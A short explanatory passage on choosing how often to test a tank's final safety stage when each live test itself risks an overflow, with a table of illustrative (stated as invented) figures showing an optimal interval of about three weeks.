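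Frequent tests have a downside if the tests themselves are risky. Suppose the tank needs its final stage once a year and overflows if that stage is out of order, and one live test in 5,000 also makes it overflow.

| Time between tests | Final stage out of order | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 5% | 20 years |
| Three months | 1.25% | 75 years |
| A month | 0.4% | 150 years |
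| A week | 0.1% | 90 years |
| A day | 0.01% | 14 years |

The risk figures are invented, but any risky test has a best interval, which here is a little over three weeks. If the plant tests more often than that, the extra tests cause more overflows than they prevent. Testing when the tank is a third full would make each test much safer, so the plant could test more often.
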